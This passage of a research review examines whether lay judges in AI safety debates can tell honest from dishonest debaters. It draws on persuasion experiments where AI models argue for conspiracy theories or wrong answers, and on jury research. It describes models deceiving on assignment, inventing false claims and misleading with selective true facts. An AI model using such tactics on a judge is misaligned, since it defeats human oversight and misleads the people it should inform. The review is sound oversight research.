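Early research on persuasion found an advantage for the first speaker in some studies, for the last speaker in others, and for neither in the rest, according to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*. One explanation, from 1959, is that persuasion works like memory. If two messages follow each other without a break, the first interferes with learning the second and so persuades more. If there is a long gap between them, the second has the advantage because it is fresher.

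LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment in which Miller and Campbell edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporizer so that each side's case formed one long block. They found that any advantage from speaking first or last depended on the delays in the procedure. *Inferring the importance of arguments* proposes that order can also matter because readers expect important arguments in a particular place, and whatever appears there influences them most.

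These findings don't firmly predict how speaking order affects judges in debate, where the speeches alternate and the judge usually decides right after reading them. Researchers can keep order from skewing their results by showing the same debate in both orders to different judges.

### Surface cues in a debate

In most of the experiments on expertise, confidence and jargon, nobody argued for the other side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested surface cues in debates between AI systems. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, argued for its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. Judges earned an extra 50 cents for picking the culprit.

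In most of the debates, one side spoke at greater length, used jargon, relied on fallacies, or kept returning to its opening facts to anchor the judge's view. This was sometimes the honest side and sometimes the dishonest one. The table shows how far each of these cues shifted verdicts towards the side that used it.

| Cue | Shift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
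| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. Each cue was tested on just 72 to 76 judges, too few to establish its effect or to rank it against the others.

When the first speaker used a cue, 66.9% of judges chose that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The 8.6 points are half of this difference of about 17 points. In debates without a cue, 70.8% chose the first speaker, so a cue helped the second speaker by about 21 points and did not help the first. Liu and colleagues' statistical model assumes that a cue helps whichever speaker uses it by the same amount, which fits these numbers poorly, although only 72 people judged the debates without cues.

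The judges also did badly without any cues. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that 37 of those 72 judges (51%) picked the culprit, about the rate expected from guessing. The task was hard by design, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story were most inclined to blame. With cues, overall accuracy was still about 52%, because the cues helped each side equally often. But if the groups were roughly equal in size, about 60% of judges were right when the honest debater used the cue, and about 43% were right when the dishonest debater used it.

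These results show that surface cues can sway people who have read both sides. The experiment cannot support the title's stronger claim that biases "compromise" debate, because nobody judged a case with only one adviser, as in consultancy. Debate may have reduced the influence of the cues or left it unchanged. If the same cues moved verdicts by 20 points when no opponent replied, a shift of 8.6 points would mean that debate had reduced their influence.

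The rebuttals were also weaker than those in a real debate. Opponents gave the same speeches whether or not the other side used a cue, so they could not point out a particular fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant. The experiment therefore tested whether cues still sway judges after a prepared reply to the other side's case. It left untested the protection that debate is supposed to offer, which is an opponent who is free to expose the cues.

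Liu and colleagues also screened the debates, keeping one with a cue only if the cue moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and moved none away. Without screening, the average effect of such cues might be smaller. But training would also select whatever persuades the judge, so the screened debates may resemble what a trained debater would produce. The debates covered only four stories, and the interval around 8.6 does not reflect how much the result might change with other stories.

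### Can judges notice the cues?

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any biased reasoning. In debates with a cue, 55% said yes, compared with 49% in debates without one. Treating these rates as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.17, close to the 0.2 typical of lie detection. Only 30% correctly named the side that used the cue, and 11% also identified which cue it was.

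Judges who correctly identified which side used the cues chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount it. But judges were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have found fault with the side they had already rejected. The judges who identified the side correctly were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), which is understandable because honest debaters used the cues as often as dishonest ones.

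Confident or experienced judges did no better. Judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and there was weak evidence that more confident judges chose the side with the cue more often. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories identified the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity. Familiarity with the particular cue made no difference to whether people followed it.

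### Speaking order or easier stories?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In debates without a cue, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, and say their balanced design isolates its effect.

But the honest debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the honest debater spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Speaking first may have helped the honest debater, or those two stories may have been easier to judge.

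Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. In the debates without cues, the six AI judges gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 on the first pair of stories and 8 out of 12 on the second, so the first pair was not easier for them. That is very little evidence, and AI judges may have order preferences of their own. Swapping the speakers within each story would separate the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

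### Judges who cited physical evidence

Liu and colleagues analysed the written explanations of 242 judges. Of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the other 186, who mostly cited things like a suspect's opportunity or behaviour. This could mean judges do better when they concentrate on concrete facts.

Most of the difference comes from one story about a stolen diamond necklace. The real thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect had suspiciously large pockets. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The pattern was reversed in a story about a missing quarterback, where 12 of the 19 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 31 of the other 41. Only three judges relied on physical evidence in the remaining two stories,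 where judges did worst.

In debates with a cue, 31 of the 45 judges who relied on physical evidence (69%) still chose the side using the cue, slightly more than the 62% among all judges who gave reasons. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that would direct judges to the evidence, but in these stories that advice would have helped mainly when the decisive clue was physical.

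## Does the truth have an advantage in persuasion?

Honest and dishonest speakers can both use length, jargon and a confident tone, but honest speakers may have an advantage if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. In that case, people would tend to reach the right answer even when they hear from only one adviser, and an opponent would add to the advantage. Otherwise, any advantage in a debate has to come from what the debaters say about each other's arguments. Experiments in which one speaker tries to persuade a listener unopposed help to show how much an opponent has to contribute.

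*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) sets out plausible arguments for and against truth having an advantage, then tests them. Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. But listeners can rarely check evidence during a conversation. A speaker willing to lie can invent whatever would be most convincing, while an honest speaker is limited to the evidence that exists.

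### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

Costello and Pelrine's team adapted a method from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the original experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence tailored to each person. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect remained two months later.

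In 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data cover 2,044 believers and show the same reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

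The method has worked on other beliefs too. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used it with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, and those with the strongest beliefs changed their minds most. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports similar success with 1,224 believers.

These experiments show that an AI system can persuade people of the truth, but not whether it was persuasive because it argued for the truth. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four studies in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far participants' beliefs moved in the intended direction on a 100-point scale,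 and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| | Fall in belief after arguing against | Rise in belief after arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
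| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, neither promoting conspiracy theories nor debunking them was consistently more persuasive. In the first study, promoting a theory moved belief 1.5 points more than debunking it (95% interval −1.0 to 4.0, where negative values favour debunking). Participants in that study also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

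In the first study, large shifts in belief were more common among people who heard arguments against a theory, a difference that the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for a theory. False arguments persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while true arguments led a smaller number to abandon a theory almost completely.

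The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which usually refused to promote a theory and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The truth had an advantage here because of how the model behaved, not because of any skill of its listeners.

After an AI had argued to participants for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A reply can therefore undo a false argument. But these participants had been told which speaker had lied, and a debate judge has to work that out.

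### Do false facts persuade as well as true ones?

The models that made the most false claims were not the most persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but increased people's belief in conspiracy theories less. This is weak evidence because it compares only a few models, which differ in many other ways, but a much larger study found a result in the same direction.

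In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Models were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

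The issues were matters of opinion, so the study could not compare true conclusions with false ones. But it did check the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. With those instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% without them.

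Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that making more inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Instructing one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Most likely, listeners respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and models make more mistakes when they produce more of it.

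Selecting replies for persuasiveness also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and then used that reply. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. Training debaters to win a judge's verdict could have the same effect if their opponents don't challenge false claims. But an opponent would find it hard to answer every claim in a speech with 25 claims, nine or ten of them wrong, and would have to pick out the errors that affect the verdict.

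Restricting what a persuader can say may help more. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it remained about as good at debunking conspiracy theories but became much worse at promoting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and often listed accurate facts that argued against the theory. When it did try, it had about 64% of its usual effect. The failures to try therefore explain a little under half of the overall drop, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

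The remaining effect shows that true statements can also mislead people. The model could leave out context or place two facts side by side to suggest a false connection. The dishonest debater in the bridge example did this by quoting a genuine closing date, which fell two days after the river peaked. Software that verifies quotations, like that of Michael and colleagues, can stop a debater from inventing a document, but an opponent is needed to produce the order signed ten days before the peak.

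### Persuasion on questions with known answers

A debate judge has to choose an answer, not just adjust how strongly they believe something, as people can with a conspiracy theory. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on this kind of choice. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, including trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Persuaders had to argue for the right or wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting.

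A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| | Alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuaders | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

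People chose the right answer 82% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45% of the time when Claude argued for that. The truth's advantage in persuasion is smaller than this gap suggests, because people would have been right 70% of the time without any help.

Odds give a fairer comparison, and by this measure none of the persuaders was much more effective when arguing for the truth. People taking the quiz alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. Claude roughly doubled these odds, to 4.7, when it argued for the truth and halved them, to 1.2, when it argued for a falsehood. The human persuaders multiplied the odds by about 1.5 when they were truthful and divided them by about 1.4 when they were deceptive. DeepSeek had more effect when it was deceptive, dividing the odds by 2.2 compared with multiplying them by 1.7 when it was truthful.

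People gained nothing overall from an adviser who was wrong half the time. Averaged across correct and incorrect advice, they answered 69% of questions correctly with Claude and 70% with human persuaders, compared with 70% alone. With DeepSeek, they averaged 71%, compared with 75% alone.

An earlier experiment seems to show that deception is more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that 1,199 people changed their beliefs about news headlines more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. But the researchers measured how far beliefs moved, and an honest explanation can't move a belief much if it is already correct.

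People became somewhat more resistant to Claude's lies as the quiz went on. Their agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments were also less likely to follow its later advice. Neither pattern appeared with human persuaders.

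### What helps people resist a false argument?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined when listeners can resist persuasion. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, that argued for an assigned answer.

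In 677 conversations, the model disagreed with the participant and its earlier accuracy did not predict whether it was right this time. Across these conversations, it persuaded people 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% of the time when it was false. If half of its answers were true, people would be right 55% of the time, the average of 81% for true answers and 29% for false ones. The lie-detection results suggest people would do about as well at picking the liar from two strangers.

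This small advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand, on a scale from 0 for a guess to 100 for certainty. As confidence rose from 50 to 90, the model's estimated success at misleading people who were right fell from 82% to 60%, while its estimated success at correcting people who were wrong fell only from 83% to 77%. The gap between true and false arguments therefore grew from about one percentage point to 17. People who were confidently right presumably knew something that conflicted with the false argument.

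This may explain why Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no average advantage for the truth, since they chose people who were unsure. It is also a problem for supervision, because judges most need help on questions where they have little knowledge to test an argument against.

In the fourth experiment, the truth helped human persuaders more clearly. In their final conversations, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI model succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. The gap was smaller for the AI model, but that difference could be due to chance. People succeeded only 26% of the time when promoting false answers they had initially rejected themselves, a weakness an AI system may not have.

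Some false answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but the model sometimes had to argue for day 5, and it gave up in 54% of those conversations. The problem is demonstrable, since anyone who understands doubling can see that the starter must be half as big on day 9 as on day 10.

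Across the experiments, AI models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 where the answer was true. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that caused most of the concessions, but GPT-5 also seems to have followed instructions more strictly. Debaters trained to win would have even less reason to concede, so judges shouldn't count on a debater conceding when its answer is false.

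Conversation may help people recognise the truth. In the third experiment, among participants who received no feedback, the AI persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time during the first four conversations. When it stated an answer without giving reasons, it succeeded 25% of the time with true answers and 32% with false ones, so the advantage does not seem to come from true answers sounding more plausible. But the advantage was small and statistically uncertain in participants' very first conversations, and some models had been consistently right and others consistently wrong, so this comparison is less reliable than the pooled one.

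People could also learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they found out the correct answers. In the first experiment, participants learned the answer after each conversation. By the fifth conversation, an AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded 95% of people, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the AI's record made almost no difference (90% and 89%).

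### How long do the effects last?

Political persuasion fades faster than the original conspiracy experiments might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o kept 36–42% of its effect after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for five to ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

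These studies don't show whether true beliefs last longer than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected the false beliefs they had created at the end of each session, as ethics required, so they could not follow those beliefs over time.

Correcting people's false beliefs does not necessarily make them better judges. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), conversations with an AI helped people correct mistakes, but over the four-week study they became less accurate at judging new items without the AI.

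Persuasion can also be much weaker in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. A debate judge's situation is more like the open conversation, and the judge gives a verdict before the effect has had time to fade.

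## How well do jurors judge expert witnesses?

Courts have asked laypeople to choose between experts for well over a century, and jurors usually have more time and responsibility than volunteers in persuasion experiments. American juries, for example, have had to decide whether the weedkiller Roundup gave plaintiffs non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer. The two sides' scientists disagreed about what studies of rodents and patients showed, and juries reached different verdicts.

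In 1901, the American jurist Learned Hand asked how jurors can tell which expert is right when courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of research on jurors and scientific evidence, traces the problem to him. A judge of an AI debate faces the same problem, although jurors also see and hear the speakers and discuss the case with one another before deciding.

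Jurors may not need to understand everything an expert says. Hans describes a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors. But the legal scholar Richard Lempert found almost all of their preferred verdicts sensible, because a fair decision did not require a scientist's understanding of the chemistry.

### Juries and trial judges

Researchers rarely know whether a real verdict was right, so they compare it with a second opinion. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases tried before them by a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of this study with 318 trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. The researchers used a questionnaire to ask trial judges for a verdict before the jury announced its own. The table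 counts half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

| | Both convict | Both acquit | Only the trial judge would convict | Only the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 64% | 14% | 19% | 3% |
| 2000–2001 | 62% | 13% | 19% | 6% |

Juries and trial judges agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. When they disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the trial judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to jurors wanting stronger proof. When trial judges rated the evidence against the defendant 4 out of 7, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. At 5 out of 7, trial judges would have convicted over 90% of the time, while juries convicted nearly 80% of the time.

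The complexity of the evidence explained little of the disagreement between jurors and trial judges. Hans finds this reassuring, because jurors who misunderstood difficult evidence should disagree with judges more often in difficult trials. But this assumes that judges understand the evidence better, or at least make different mistakes. If an expert misleads the jurors and the judge in the same way, they will agree.

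### From agreement to accuracy

Judges and juries would sometimes agree even if both ignored the evidence. In 1950s trials, excluding those with hung juries, juries convicted 67.9% of defendants and judges would have convicted 83.5%. If each had chosen verdicts at random at those rates, both would have convicted in 57% of trials and both would have acquitted in 5%, so they would have agreed in 62%. They actually agreed in 80%.

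Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, showed how to estimate accuracy from agreement without knowing which verdicts were right. Suppose that juries and trial judges are each right with probability p, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The rate of agreement, a, is therefore:

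a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = ½ × [1 + √(2a − 1)]. Agreement was 76.9% in the later trials, again excluding undecided juries, so p is about 87%. For the 1950s trials, p is 89%. On these figures, about one verdict in eight or nine was wrong.

The equation has a second solution, 13% for the later trials, because a judge and jury who were both usually wrong would also often agree. Spencer uses the higher solution and regards it as a probable upper limit. If judges were ten percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate of jury accuracy in the later trials would fall to 82%. The estimate would also fall if judges and juries tended to make the same mistakes, for example because the same mistaken eyewitness convinced both, since they would then agree on more wrong verdicts.

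Spencer also fitted a statistical model that treats each defendant's guilt as unknown and accounts for how strong the jury and the trial judge thought the evidence was. In one version, juries were right 83% of the time and trial judges 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juries convicted an estimated 25% of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. The trial judges would have convicted 37% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 2% of those who were.

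The juries were right an estimated 83% of the time, but the model implies that about 72% of the defendants were guilty, so convicting everyone would have been right about 72% of the time. These estimates are rough because they come from 290 trials in four courts that researchers did not choose at random.

These were ordinary felony trials, not selected for their scientific evidence. Lempert reviewed 13 unusually long or technical trials and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In one weaker case, an expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as if they would all become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors had reasoned sensibly from what they heard, but they could not know what the defence had left out.

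Jurors in real trials also seem to pay attention to what experts say. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Of the 257 questions that jurors asked experts, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causes. These jurors were interested in more than the experts' credentials, although asking good questions doesn't guarantee good verdicts.

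### Which flaws do jurors notice?

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which testimony is sound. Kovera and McAuliff used an invented expert in a sexual harassment case, whose study seemed to show that sexually suggestive material changes how men behave towards women at work. Such a study can go wrong in several ways:

- Its measure of behaviour may not capture harassment, so it has poor construct validity.
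- It may lack a control group of men who did not see the material.
- It may contain a confound, meaning that the two groups differed in some other way that could explain the result.
- The researcher may know which men saw the material and treat or rate them differently, which is experimenter bias.

In *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999), students serving as mock jurors heard testimony based on research with good or poor construct validity. This made no difference to how valid they thought the testimony was. They responded instead to cues such as whether other scientists generally accepted the research. It is reasonable to consider this, since other scientists are better placed to find faults, but it is little help when the only people who understand a claim are the ones arguing about it.

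McAuliff, Kovera and Nuñez (2009) tested the other three flaws on members of the public. Participants rated a study without a control group below a sound one, but did not mark studies down for a confound or experimenter bias. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) found the same pattern among 223 people who read about a child sexual abuse case. People may notice a missing control group because the idea is familiar. About 60% of American adults can identify the value of a control group, according to survey figures that Hans cites.

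Jurors can miss even that flaw. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera says that jurors in several studies failed to recognise problems including missing control groups. Mock jurors may also be less critical in a trial than elsewhere, perhaps because they assume that courts admit only valid evidence, according to research quoted in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

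Noticing a weakness in expert testimony doesn't always change a verdict. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition. But this difference did not consistently carry over to their verdicts or their views of the child and the defendant. Similarly, a dishonest debater can still win if the judge notices a flaw in their argument but doesn't act on it.

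### Credentials and complex testimony

Jurors who want to get the answer right may still rely on credentials if they cannot follow the testimony. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested this by showing 54 adults a one-hour video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert had either outstanding or more modest credentials, and gave the same evidence in either plain or technical language. For example, the expert said that PCBs caused "liver disease" in the plain version and "hepatomegaly" in the technical one. The company's expert always had outstanding credentials and used technical language.

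| Worker's expert | Voted for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, outstanding credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, outstanding credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was technical. When the testimony was plain, the expert with modest credentials was slightly more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. This fits the two-route account of persuasion.

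The verdicts are weak evidence because the groups were so small. The reported totals imply that about 11 of 12 people sided with the highly qualified technical expert, against 10 of 16 for the less qualified one. Cooper and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant, but with those counts, the test they used shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 18% of the time. The estimates of what caused the cancer show a much clearer effect.

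Technical language also made the highly qualified expert more convincing, which Cooper and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that impressive credentials and impressive language may reinforce each other once people stop following the content. The mock jurors did miss some of the content, answering about 7.3 of ten true-or-false questions correctly, when guessing would have averaged five.

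In a debate, the honest debater could reduce this effect by restating an opponent's technical claim in plain words. That would help only if the judge trusted the restatement and the claim could be simplified without distorting it.

### Forensic evidence and error rates

Forensic examiners link a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, to a suspect. How much a match proves depends partly on how often the method is wrong. Schweitzer (2016), in *Communicating Forensic Science*, tested whether jurors take that error rate into account, using two invented trials that depended on a bitemark or a fingerprint. Across three experiments, 904 people read summaries online, and another 876 watched realistic videos in person and then deliberated in groups of six to eight.

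In the first experiment, the examiner's experience increased the credibility of the evidence more than any other factor. Whether scientists had tested the method made no overall difference in either the first or the third experiment. Schweitzer calls this worrying because experience tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate. But the examiner's experience did not directly affect verdicts.

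The second experiment varied how certain the examiner sounded. Guilty verdicts were over three times as likely when the examiner said that the defendant was definitely the source as when the examiner said that the evidence was "consistent" with the defendant. This difference is partly reasonable, because the first statement also makes a stronger claim. But jurors who ignore whether anyone has tested the method have little basis for judging whether that claim is justified.

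In the third experiment, some examiners admitted that identifications like theirs can be mistaken. This admission weakened the bitemark evidence but slightly strengthened the fingerprint evidence. Schweitzer suggests that jurors interpreted it in light of what they already believed about each method. If so, making debaters disclose how often they are wrong may affect judges differently depending on the topic of the debate.

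Jurors also have difficulty with numbers. Suppose that DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect, that one person in 1,000 would match by chance, and that 10,000 other people could have left it. About ten of those people would also match. With no other evidence, the chance that the suspect left the DNA is therefore about one in 11, or 9%. Hans describes two common mistakes. One is to conclude that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be guilty, which researchers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The other is to dismiss the match because other people would match too, although in this example the match raises the probability that the suspect left the DNA about 900-fold.

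Jurors respond to how rare a match is, but also to how that rarity is expressed. Hans reports that people find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than a chance of 1 in 1,000, although the two are equal. People who are good with numbers are less affected by such differences.

### Are trial judges any better?

Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, American federal trial judges have had to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked trial judges whether they would admit the harassment expert's testimony, and varied whether the study behind it had a control group, a confound or a risk of experimenter bias. As Kovera recounts for the Association for Psychological Science, none of these differences affected the judges' decisions. Among lawyers who read the same materials, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, and the quality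 of the study made no difference to them either.

If these findings hold in real courts, jurors may trust evidence because a trial judge has admitted it, even though trial judges admit flawed studies as readily as sound ones.

Legal training doesn't remove more general biases either. Hans cites Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), who found that trial judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as people without legal training. Hans also describes a study in which law students and state court judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views, much as the students in Lord and colleagues' study had done.

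Predictions that can be checked against later outcomes offer a clearer test of trial judges' skill. Courts often have to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and researchers can compare those predictions with those of statistical tools. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) finds that these comparisons are difficult and give mixed results, so they do not show that legal experience gives trial judges a clear advantage.

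If juries and trial judges overlook the same flaws in a study, their mistakes are not independent. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the verdict is right, and Spencer's estimate of 87% is too high for trials that depend on flawed studies. Experience of presiding over disputes does not replace knowledge of the subject, so experienced debate judges may not be good at technical questions.

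### How far can mock trials be trusted?

Critics of mock-jury research object that its student participants are less varied than real jurors. The students read a short summary instead of listening for days, give a verdict alone instead of having to persuade one another, and know that nobody will go to prison. Some of these differences seem to matter less than others.

Members of the public missed confounds and experimenter bias just as students did, so jurors' failure to notice flaws in research can't be explained by the use of student samples. Schweitzer's main results don't depend on written summaries either, because the examiner's experience and certainty mattered most both to people who read two pages online and to people who watched a video of up to 40 minutes. But none of these participants decided a real case, so the results don't show how responsibility for a real defendant would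 affect their judgments.

Deliberation makes more difference, though not always in the same direction. In Schweitzer's second experiment, forensic evidence in the defendant's favour had little influence on people's first impressions, but after they deliberated it mattered nearly as much as the examiner's certainty. Deliberation did not make people care whether scientists had tested the method. Members of a group can point out evidence that others overlooked, but this doesn't easily correct a mistake they all share.

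Mock jurors in *Science in the Jury Box* understood DNA evidence better after deliberating, and Hans, who worked on the study, reports that people with less education improved the most. *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* found systematic differences between individual jurors' decisions and those of whole juries. However, the review *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* found limited and contradictory evidence that deliberation reduces bias.

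*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) found that the same information can affect individuals and groups differently. Mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one of whom had much better research. Individuals judged more accurately when something led them to focus on the research. In groups, however, jurors who favoured the better expert were more persuasive when they talked more about matters such as credentials, even though credentials were a poor guide to the truth.

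The artificial features of mock trials are partly an advantage for predicting how people will judge AI debates. Like mock jurors, most debate judges read text, decide alone and have little at stake personally. Experiments without deliberation may therefore describe debate judges better than studies of real juries do. Jurors overlooked flawed research most often in those experiments.

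## Does hearing both sides help a lay judge?

Jurors who overlook a flaw in an expert's study might still see it once someone points it out. The US Supreme Court relied on this possibility in its 1993 decision on scientific evidence. According to Kovera's account for the Association for Psychological Science, the Court expected cross-examination, contradictory evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect jurors from bad science that the trial judge had admitted. AI debate depends on a similar hope that judges will recognize a flaw in one debater's argument when the other points it out.

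### When parties can hide facts but not invent them

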